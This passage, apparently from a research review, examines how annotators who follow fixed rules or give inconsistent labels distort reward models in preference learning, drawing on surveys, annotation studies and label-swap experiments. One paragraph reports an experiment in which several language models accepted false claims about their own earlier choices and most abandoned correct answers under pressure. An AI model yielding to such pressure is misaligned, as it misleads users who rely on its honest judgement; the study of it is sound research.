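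In an even starker example from the Madison survey, the preferred model and the model with three unrestricted classes differ by just four points of log-likelihood. Most of their valuations differ by 10% to 20%, but the unrestricted model's estimate for the programme against disease-carrying mosquitoes at low risk is nine times as high. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the very large, poorly determined coefficients of people who never chose the status quo. That is a good reason to distrust the higher estimate, but it doesn't show that the lower one is correct.

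Comparing fits before and after deletion is even less informative, because the models are fitted to different people. Removing all the problematic Danish respondents raised adjusted $\rho^2$, a measure of how much better a model predicts than guessing, from 0.04 to 0.21. Removing Australian commuters who always chose the lowest toll lowered it from 0.29 to 0.27 in the first survey, probably because their choices had been easy to predict. Neither change shows whether the new estimate of the value of time is more accurate.

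None of these surveys had a record of people's true preferences to compare with the estimates. Testing a model on choices that weren't used to fit it would guard against overfitting, but wouldn't show whether its estimates match those preferences. For example, a model can correctly predict that a bored respondent will choose the cheapest journey again without revealing what that person would pay to save an hour.

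## Evidence from people who label language-model responses

Research on people who label language-model responses has mostly examined whether they repeat their own judgements, rather than whether they follow a fixed rule. None of the studies below reports how many annotators always pick the left response, always reject both or always declare a tie, so they provide no figure comparable to the non-trading rates of 1% to 63% in transport surveys.

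### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets that record who gave each rating. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

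Both figures probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and people who give different scores to different responses aren't contradicting themselves. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance. In a pair about animal cruelty, for example, one prompt asked for more graphic detail than the other. The 240 cases also include 106 in which someone rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, a pattern the paper's appendix classifies as consistent.

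The paper also reports a median inconsistency rate of 56% per PRISM annotator. That figure is more consistent with the 43,933 pairs in an appendix table than with the 683 pairs in the main text. Differences between responses may also inflate it.

The clearest evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which someone rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the cases to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to errors such as not reading the response, and one to a sincere but unsettled view. They selected the cases for their inconsistency, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such changes are.

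Three of the PluriHarms pairs each contained the same request in different words. In 71% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points, and in 17% they were more than 30 apart. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across all annotators, the second wording scored 15 points lower on average, so the wording shifted ratings in one direction as well as adding noise.

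We can't tell from these ratings how often pairwise labels would change. An annotator who scores two responses 80 and 60 in the morning and 50 and 30 in the afternoon has lowered both scores by 30 points but still prefers the same response.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each person's PluriHarms ratings vary within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm. For annotator $a$ and topic $t$, they calculate

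$$R_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings on topic } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings, of the same size}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the topic as across prompts in general. The calculation uses only topics on which the person rated at least five prompts.

Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and an annotator's ratio and average rating had a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. They then simulated panels of five annotators who decide by majority whether a prompt is harmful (scores above 50). They report that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

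The exact size of this effect is unclear. The appendix counts 17 changed prompts when the panels contain only low-ratio annotators, but 17 isn't 18.6% of any whole number of prompts. A natural comparison would be the number of labels that change after removing half the annotators at random, since a panel of five can easily choose either label when annotators disagree.

A more basic problem is that the ratio doesn't measure self-contradiction, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Suppose two annotators each rate five harmless prompts at 0, and also rate five prompts on one topic that range from slightly to extremely harmful. The stricter annotator rates all five harmful prompts at 100, for a ratio of 0. The more permissive one rates them at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, for a ratio of 0.69. Both might give the same ratings the next day. The permissive annotator looks less consistent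 because their ratings have more room to vary, while the strict annotator's are all at the top of the scale. This could explain part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness.

The strict annotator might also be following a rule that everything on this topic is harmful. The filter would keep this person because their ratings are consistent. If 10% of annotators follow such a rule and a developer removes the half of the pool whose ratings vary most, the rule-followers will make up 20% of the annotators who remain.

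Inconsistency and rule-following are therefore close to opposites, except in annotators who choose responses by their position. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether using their measures to filter or weight preference data improves a reward model.

### Whether annotators differ in stable ways

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the ratio varies smoothly across annotators, without separate clusters of good and bad ones, and that it depends more on the topic than on the person. Both findings seem to count against the usual assumption in latent class models that each annotator stays in one class.

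The second finding comes from a statistical model of 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators. Topics accounted for a variance of 0.036 and annotators for only 0.008, with 0.026 unexplained. The model also included age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures, none of which significantly predicted the ratio at the 5% level. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't a stable individual trait that a developer could predict.

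The data support the claim about prediction better than the claim about stability. Each annotator has ratios for about 23 topics, so averaging them reduces the unexplained variance to about $0.026/23 = 0.001$. The variance between annotators is much larger, at 0.008, so the averages would mostly reflect real differences between people, even if a questionnaire can't predict them. Part of the topic effect may come from the prompts, because a topic whose prompts differ widely in harm raises everyone's ratio. Whether a person's ratio would be similar a month later is unknown.

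The smooth distribution also doesn't rule out classes of annotators who follow a fixed rule. The ratio measures how much ratings vary, and a handful of such annotators among 100 might not form a visible cluster.

The topic effect is still a reason not to assign each annotator a single class across all topics. Suppose 30% of annotators avoid refusals, choosing one by mistake in 2% of comparisons, while the rest choose refusals half the time. One annotator rejects the refusal in all ten comparisons about medicine but chooses it in five of ten comparisons about other subjects. A model with one class per person gives a 0.1% probability that this annotator avoids refusals. Treating the medical comparisons separately gives a 99.7% probability that the annotator avoids refusals in medicine.

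Separate classes for each topic would capture such rules, just as one class in the Madison mosquito survey covered people who rejected everything except when the risk was high. However, each decision about a person's class would then use fewer relevant comparisons.

### Secretly swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic HH, with the sides randomised. After ten of these comparisons, a new page asked them to justify their choice. Six of these pages showed the response they had picked, and four showed the one they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. The pages didn't label the response A or B or show the other response.

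Participants reported the switch in 9% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's title of "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 9% understates how many people noticed something. Wu counted a detection only if the person wrote in their justification that the response was not the one they had chosen. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had reported no swaps described the manipulation. Others wrote reasons that matched their original choice instead of the response they were shown.

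Wu interprets the result as evidence that annotators construct their preferences during the task, and that labels may therefore be unstable. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because the swap came after the choice and nobody judged the same pair again. A person can weigh two responses carefully and then forget which one they picked. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, but those labels came from other people, who may have different tastes.

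The results bear more clearly on written justifications, which HelpSteer3 required with every label. Participants' reasons for swapped responses were similar in length and timing to their reasons for real choices. A sensible justification therefore shows that the annotator has read the response they are defending, but it is weak evidence of why they chose it.

Someone who always clicks left without reading would probably not notice that their choice had been swapped, but someone who never picks refusals might well notice a refusal presented as their own choice. Wu's main result combines all participants, so we can't tell from it whether either kind of person took part.

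AI judges have different weaknesses. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between responses and then calmly told each model that it had picked the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models seem to rely on their earlier written reasoning to detect the error. When the first answer contained only a label, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most models gave in to direct pressure even when Wu described their choice correctly. When asked to reconsider, 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

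### Position and length

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 29 professional annotators with those of GPT-4o on Chinese responses. GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever response came later, but the annotators had no significant position preference. Both leaned towards the longer response when the lengths differed moderately, but the annotators tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. Wen and colleagues describe these preferences as not very pronounced.

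In the training data, the responses that GPT-4o preferred were on average 16% longer than the ones it rejected, compared with 2% for human annotators. In the human-labelled benchmark, the preferred responses were on average 2% to 4% shorter. These figures allow only a rough comparison, because the groups contain different prompts and a reward model had filtered GPT-4o's labels.

The human result may not apply to anonymous crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues' annotators all had university degrees. Two of them labelled each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement, and other teams then checked samples of the work. An annotator who always clicked left would have had trouble passing these checks.

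As with position, averages can't distinguish a mild preference for longer responses from a rule of always choosing them. If longer responses win 55% of comparisons, all annotators may slightly prefer them, or 10% may always choose them while the rest are indifferent to length.

The closest thing to a count comes from the swap test in *PARIKSHA*. Average consistency was more than 90%, so if annotators repeated similar numbers of pairs, fewer than 10% of them can have been left-clickers, even if everyone else was perfectly consistent. This limit applies to one project and doesn't cover people who always declare a tie or never choose a refusal, because they pass the test.

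### Annotators under strain

People might also adopt a rule partway through their work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that annotators under sustained stress, for example from reading about violence and abuse, come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

Let $p_0$ be the usual probability of preferring one response, $f$ the share of labels that people give under strain, and $\delta$ the change in probability that strain causes. The pooled probability is then $p_0 + f\delta$, which is another form of the earlier contamination formula.

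In one of their examples, strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability of choosing the favoured response by 15 percentage points on those labels. An overall preference of 50% therefore becomes 53%, which adds 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. Training the chatbot can magnify this effect. The training rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the original model, with the strength of the penalty set by $\lambda$. In the ideal case, an extra reward gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the extra 0.12 more than triples those odds.

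Shared working conditions can also make annotators' errors similar. If $N$ annotators work in groups of $n$ and responses within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they provide as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent annotators. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this is only 48. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure.

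Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all of these numbers for illustration, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference annotators. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, not from people who compare chatbot responses. Testing whether annotators' preferences change as they see more disturbing material would require records that only labelling companies and developers have.

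Fixed classes could also fail when an annotator's behaviour changes partway through. For example, an annotator might judge 50 pairs properly, then get tired and click left on the next 50. If the responses are placed at random, this annotator chooses the left one about 75% of the time overall, which fits neither an ordinary annotator nor a strict left-clicker. An analyst could find the change by splitting the labels by time, if the dataset records timestamps and annotators' identities.

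### What the datasets record

The table compares what five datasets record about their annotators. Any figure for labels per person is an average calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | People and labels | Form of the final labels | Ties and "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 people | Scores linked to each person | Equal scores are possible, and two low scores can show that both responses are bad |
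| PluriHarms | 100 people, with at least five ratings on each of about 23 topics | Scores linked to each person | Not applicable, because people rated single prompts |
| CHEEMS benchmark | 29 people, at least 430 comparisons of three responses each | One merged ranking per prompt | Ties allowed, and annotators could discard garbled responses |
| HelpSteer3 | More than 6,400 people, about 20 to 30 labels each | Average of the three closest labels | No ties, and the team removed samples with a "neither" label |
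| Anthropic HH | About 115 people, roughly 1,500 labels each if one person judged each pair | One chosen and one rejected response | Neither appears in the published pairs |

Anthropic HH would be the most useful of these for finding rule-followers, because each person gave so many labels, but the published pairs don't identify the annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably include annotator identifiers. Ghafouri and colleagues say that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates a response twice.

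Missing identifiers also make known problems harder to interpret. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared labels in Anthropic HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with explicit principles such as respecting privacy. They conclude that annotators often interpret the principles arbitrarily. Pooled labels can't show whether this comes from a few people who ignore the principles or from occasional lapses by almost everyone.

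Merging labels can hide the same information. When the rankings in CHEEMS form a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, Wen and colleagues treat the three responses as equally good. This produces a usable ranking, but one annotator following a rule may have caused the circle.

PRISM is the most promising of the five for a first count of people who avoid refusals. An analyst could sort its responses into refusals and answers, turn each person's scores into comparisons, and list everyone who never scored a refusal above an answer. Because people wrote their own prompts, some will have seen very few refusals. If ordinary annotators prefer the refusal 30% of the time, 34% of those with three comparisons between a refusal and an answer will never choose the refusal, compared with 3% of those with ten.

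## Controlled experiments with simulated and altered labels

In a controlled experiment, researchers can set the true reward themselves or alter labels in a known way, and then measure the error in the learned reward. Surveys and annotation studies don't allow this measurement because they have no record of people's true preferences.

The ideal experiment would simulate ordinary annotators alongside some who always choose one kind of response, always avoid one kind, or reject everything, and compare the rewards learned by a Bradley-Terry model and a latent class model. A search of preprints found no such experiment. The studies below swap labels or simulate people with different tastes, so they are only indirect evidence about annotators who follow such rules.

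### Errors that shrink as the gap grows

Researchers simulated imperfect annotators before most work on chatbots was done. B-Pref (2021), a benchmark by Kimin Lee and colleagues for reinforcement learning from preferences, used simulated teachers. Chidambaram and colleagues cite it as early work that accounts for annotators' personalities, and they describe the area as still open.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues proposed a general model of annotator error in which the chance that a label favours the better response rises from at least 50% towards 100% as the gap between the true rewards widens. The function relating this chance to the gap can otherwise take any form, and Bradley-Terry labels are a special case.

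Avoiders break this assumption. In the running example, A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and 30% of annotators never choose C. The better response gets 73.1% of labels when A is paired with B, but only 51.2% when B is paired with C, although the reward gap is 1 in both pairs. It gets 61.7% when A is paired with C, where the gap is 2. The share of correct labels therefore depends on which responses are in the pair as well as on the gap.

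Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. They propose an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and they use the log odds of winning as the reward. But if all pairs are equally common, the probability of winning is the Borda count, which ranks B above C in the example. The classifier would place B 1.17 above A and C 0.98 above A, so it makes the same mistake as the Bradley-Terry fit.

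They also prove that a model that agrees with almost all the labels must rank most pairs correctly, but the guarantee is weak. If the model disagrees with a share $x$ of the labels, their theorem can guarantee at best that it ranks a share $1 - 4\sqrt{x}$ of pairs correctly. This exceeds 50% only if the model disagrees with fewer than 1.6% of the labels, and reward models trained on human labels often disagree with about a third.

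They also propose comparing responses to different prompts. The gaps between such responses are wider on average, so more labels should be correct. Wider gaps would do little to correct avoiders' labels, because C can't win more than 70% of its comparisons, however bad its rival is.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu, who tested whether people notice a swapped choice, also trained reward models on altered labels from Anthropic HH, using 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs and left the test labels unchanged. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a text generator with 2 billion. Both used the Bradley-Terry loss.

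Although nobody in this experiment follows a rule, it tells us something about annotators who always click left. Swapping a random share $s$ of labels changes the probability that the better response wins from $P$ to

$$(1-2s)\,P + s.$$

This equals the pooled probability when a share $2s$ of annotators always click left and the software places responses at random. Swapping 10% of labels therefore has the same effect as having 20% of annotators always click left. The table shows the results for DeBERTa.

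| Labels swapped | Equivalent share of left-clickers | Drop in accuracy on test labels | Test pairs where the predicted winner changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points | Not reported |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Accuracy started at about 67% and fell slowly because randomly swapping fewer than half the labels shrinks the gaps between rewards without reversing them. The average reward gap between winners and losers fell much faster. Wu estimates that this gap halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

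With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit would halve very small reward gaps when 25% of labels are flipped, and larger gaps at lower flip rates. A gap of 2, for example, would halve at 20%. Gemma's figure is above 25%, the highest rate such a fit could produce, so it must partly reflect how the network learned from limited data or the S-shaped curve that Wu used to estimate it.

Avoidance does more harm than random swaps that alter the same number of labels. In the running example, if every pair is equally common, the avoiders' rule changes about 16% of the labels ordinary annotators would have given and puts B ahead of C in the Bradley-Terry fit. If we instead swapped 16% of labels at random, C would still win 66% of its comparisons with B and rank first.

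The original labels also contained errors. Annotators and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons in this dataset, from which Wu infers 10% to 15% noise. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, that level of agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%.

### From accuracy to the chosen response

Wu then trained a reward model on altered labels, as in the DeBERTa and Gemma experiments, to test whether the damage affects which responses a system selects. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on altered labels picked the best of the first $N$, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored its pick.

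With no labels swapped, selection raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. At that rate the labels contain no information, so accuracy on the test labels also falls to chance, which a developer would notice. Rates of 10% to 30% are more worrying, because selection gets worse while accuracy falls by less than five points.

The response each reward model selected scored higher as $N$ increased, even when the model was trained on pure noise. This is true of any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer therefore can't use a rising score as evidence that responses are improving.

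The judge in this test was a reward model trained on the original labels, not a known true reward. If the original annotators tended to avoid refusals, the judge would have learned the same bias and would penalise a reward model that had corrected it. The experiment measures the damage from additional noise, but it can't detect a bias already in the data.

The experiment also produced a length bias that didn't come from the altered labels. With half the labels swapped, they favoured no kind of response, yet the rank correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.39. A developer who finds that a reward model favours long responses would need to check the labels before concluding that annotators had a rule about length.

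### Swapping close or lopsided pairs

In another version of the experiment, Wu chose which 30% of labels to swap by the size of the reward gap between the responses. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly eliminated the reward signal in both models. For DeBERTa, it changed the predicted winner in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs had the largest gaps.

Bradley-Terry theory predicts the opposite. Suppose a single feature determines the reward, and the reward gap is 0.5 in 30% of pairs, 1 in 40% and 2 in 30%. Swapping every label on the pairs with the smallest gap lowers all the fitted gaps by about 15%. Swapping every label on the pairs with the largest gap reverses the fitted order of all the responses, because those pairs carry most of the information about the feature.

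Wu does not explain the discrepancy. Until someone does, the result is weak support for the paper's conclusion that errors on close comparisons are especially harmful. We can also learn little from it about avoidance, which depends on the kind of response and can affect both close and lopsided pairs.

### Simulated people with known utilities

Aouad and colleagues come closest to the ideal experiment, because they compare a standard fit with a latent class model and measure the error against known utilities. They simulated 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's answers and recorded the probability that, answering as that person, it would choose one response over the other.

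They then fitted a separate utility function to each simulated person's probabilities. The average of these 200 functions is the true reward that the methods have to recover. To create the labels, they drew people at random and used each person's utility function to sample choices on five pairs.

The table compares the standard Bradley-Terry fit with the sign estimator, which looks for the ranking that agrees with the most labels. The angle is between the learned and true feature weights, and disagreement is the share of pairs that the learned and true rewards rank differently. In the later rows, people's deviations from the average have a higher variance.

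| Variance of tastes | Angle, standard fit | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, standard fit | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 66° | 43° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 71° | 47° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

If responses varied equally in every direction, a 63° angle between the rewards would make them disagree on 35% of pairs. They actually disagree on only 11.6%, so much of the error concerns features that seldom differ between two responses. The disagreement rate is therefore more useful to a developer than the angle.

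The paper is inconsistent about the improvement. The first row of the table implies a 29% reduction in disagreement, while the main text reports a reduction of about 40%, from roughly 13% to less than 8%.

Aouad and colleagues also tested a latent class model, fitted by expectation-maximisation. With two groups, the model did better than the standard fit, but with three or five it did worse than with two. The sign estimator did best, even though it ignores which labels came from the same person. The researchers suggest that splitting the data left too few labels per group, or that the algorithm converged to poor solutions.

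This result may not carry over to annotators who follow rules. The simulated people's choice probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Suppose one group chooses a certain kind of response 55% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 45% of the time. If someone chooses that kind five times out of five, the probability that they belong to the first group rises only from 50% to 73%. By contrast, five rejections of C in the running example raise the probability that an annotator is an avoider from 30% to 99.7%.

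Latent class models should therefore have a much easier task with avoiders than with these simulated people, if the labels include enough comparisons with C. Researchers could test this with the same setup by making 10%, 20% or 30% of the simulated people refuse to choose one kind of response, leaving their underlying utilities unchanged, and comparing the methods again.

### Expectation-maximisation with DPO

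Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO, a latent class version of direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses expectation-maximisation to train one language model for each group of annotators.

One experiment used 990 phrases from a personality questionnaire, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five traits. The researchers created three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and calculated how much each would like a phrase. They simulated choices between two phrases with the Bradley-Terry model and choices among three with its extension to three options. Each simulated person made only one choice.

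The table shows how often the trained models correctly predicted new choices. For methods with several language models, the researchers used whichever one suited each personality best. The last column is an average weighted by each personality's share of the population.

| Method | First type (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third type (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
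| EM-DPO, choices from pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices from threes | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Clusters based on text, pairs | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 56.1% |
| Clusters based on text, threes | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| One model per type, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

With pairwise choices, EM-DPO was no more accurate on average than a single model. This fits the theoretical result that opposite types cannot be identified from one pairwise label per person. Choices among three phrases improved accuracy by only 2.4 points, compared with 16.4 points from knowing everyone's type. Some of the 2.4-point gain may come from having more data, because choosing one phrase out of three shows that the person prefers it to two others.

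In the second experiment, each simulated person provided 32 pairwise labels, which gave the algorithm much more information about individuals. The simulated people, from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, answered opinion-poll questions with the same probabilities as real respondents from their country. The researchers recorded a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected answer. Weighted by country, accuracy was 73.9% for a single DPO model, 74.2% for EM-DPO and 74.8% for models trained with the true countries.

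Even perfect knowledge of the countries improved accuracy by less than a point, so the small gain from latent classes doesn't show that they are useless. A better test would include groups that differ more, such as ordinary annotators and avoiders.

Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise the reward margin, the average difference between the winner's and loser's scores. EM-DPO's margins were larger than those of the models trained with the true countries, which they interpret as a sign that it found further structure within countries. But larger margins could reflect overconfidence, because a model can double its margins by doubling every score, without changing which response it ranks higher in any pair.

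The researchers also combine the models into one that limits the worst loss for any group. In the personality experiment, this lowered the largest loss from 4.14 with a single DPO model to 3.44. They calculated these losses using the groups and rewards inferred by EM-DPO, although they knew the true personalities. The result therefore shows that the combined model treats the inferred groups more equally, but not that it serves the simulated people better.

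### Several orderings in one language model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply a similar mixture to choices made by language models. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and they varied the wording of the question and the order of the options.

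Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ordering with random errors could explain the choices. Under such an ordering, if most choices favour $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$, then $i$ should beat $k$ at least as often as $i$ beats $j$ and at least as often as $j$ beats $k$. They sorted the items by Borda count and measured the average shortfall across groups of three. They rejected the single ordering for nearly every combination of model and task, even when they held the wording and order of options fixed.

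The running example violates this condition, because C usually beats B, but B beats A more often than C does. The test's measure would still be zero, because avoiders have already pushed B above C in the Borda count. With 20% avoiders, C still ranks first and the measure is 2.6 percentage points. A developer who used the test on human labels could therefore miss the cases where avoidance does the most harm.

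The mixture model has up to five components, each with its own scores and its own probability of guessing.

In most cases, the mixture model predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as the Bradley-Terry models with a single ordering. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

For jokes and city populations, the gains in prediction were small or absent, even though the mixture found more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five. Some of the fits to language models had the equivalent of almost five equally common components, so their details are uncertain.

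In the city task, a mixture can describe a model's choices without getting closer to the truth. Two components of the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver third, nearly level with New York, while the main component ranked it 41st. The components capture a pattern in the model's mistakes, and at least two of them are wrong about Denver.

The study also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. In one component, with 59% of the weight, choices tended to save children and pregnant women, and in another, with 26%, they tended to save people of high status. The mixture draws a new component for every comparison, so the 26% could mean that about a quarter of people consistently favour high-status people, or that everyone favours them about a quarter of the time.

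### Predicting labels and recovering the reward

These experiments define success in different ways. Pukdee and colleagues ask separately which reward a dataset yields and whether high reward leads to good performance. A third measure, prediction of new labels, can give a different result from both.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF (2025)* tested performance with real people, who compared short stretches of behaviour in a task whose reward function the researchers had set. The researchers taught one group about the reward and trained it to judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Regret-based models fitted to this group's labels led to near-optimal performance more often than those fitted to labels from an untrained group.

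| Experiment | How labels differed from those of identical ordinary annotators | Did the method use annotators' identities? | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Random swaps, or swaps based on the reward gap | No | Original labels, and scores from a model trained on them |
| Aouad and colleagues | Different tastes | Only in the latent class fit | True average reward |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, personalities | Different tastes | Yes, but with one choice each | New simulated labels |
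| Chidambaram and colleagues, countries | Different tastes | Yes, with 32 labels each | New simulated labels |
| Chawla and colleagues | Unknown variation within each language model | No separate annotators | Choices on new pairs |
| *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* | Training in how to judge | By group | Performance under the true reward |

New labels usually come from the same pool of annotators as the training labels. A reward model that has learned the pool's rules will predict them well, and one that has ignored the rules will predict them badly. In the running example, suppose all three pairs are equally common and we test rewards on new labels from the same pool:

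| Share who avoid C | Standard fit's ranking, best first | Labels the standard fit predicts | Labels the true reward predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | C, B, A | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 30% | B, C, A | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| 60% | B, A, C | 69.5% | 45.9% |

With 60% avoiders, the standard fit ranks the best response last, yet it predicts more than two thirds of the labels, while the true reward predicts fewer than half. Adding avoiders also raises the standard fit's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.5%, so a developer could think the learned reward is improving when it is getting worse.

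Accuracy measures only which response a model favours. Log loss, which Bradley-Terry training minimises, also penalises misplaced confidence, and lower values are better. With 30% avoiders, the true reward has an average log loss of 0.759 per label, while assigning each response a 50% chance gives 0.693. The standard fit reaches 0.651. A latent class model given the rule and the share of avoiders, but not which annotator produced each new label, reaches 0.647. Although this is only 0.004 lower than the standard fit, the two models rank different responses first.

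Knowing which annotator gave each label makes the difference in prediction much larger. A latent class model that correctly classified every annotator would correctly predict 82.0% of labels in the example, with 78.1% for ordinary annotators and 91.0% for avoiders. If half the annotators were avoiders, its accuracy would rise to 84.6% because people who follow a rule are easier to predict, but the avoiders' labels would still provide no information about how good C is.

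The model could fit the avoiders' choices with a rule and a reward of 2 for C, or with no rule and a reward of −20 for C. The two fits make practically identical predictions, but C's average reward is 2 in the first and −4.6 in the second, which moves C from first place to last.

The designer of a simulation knows what annotators who avoid an option really think of it, because the designer decides this. With real annotators, a study could set the rewards in a simple task, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* did, and ask some participants to avoid one kind of option. The researchers would then know both the correct reward and who was following the rule.
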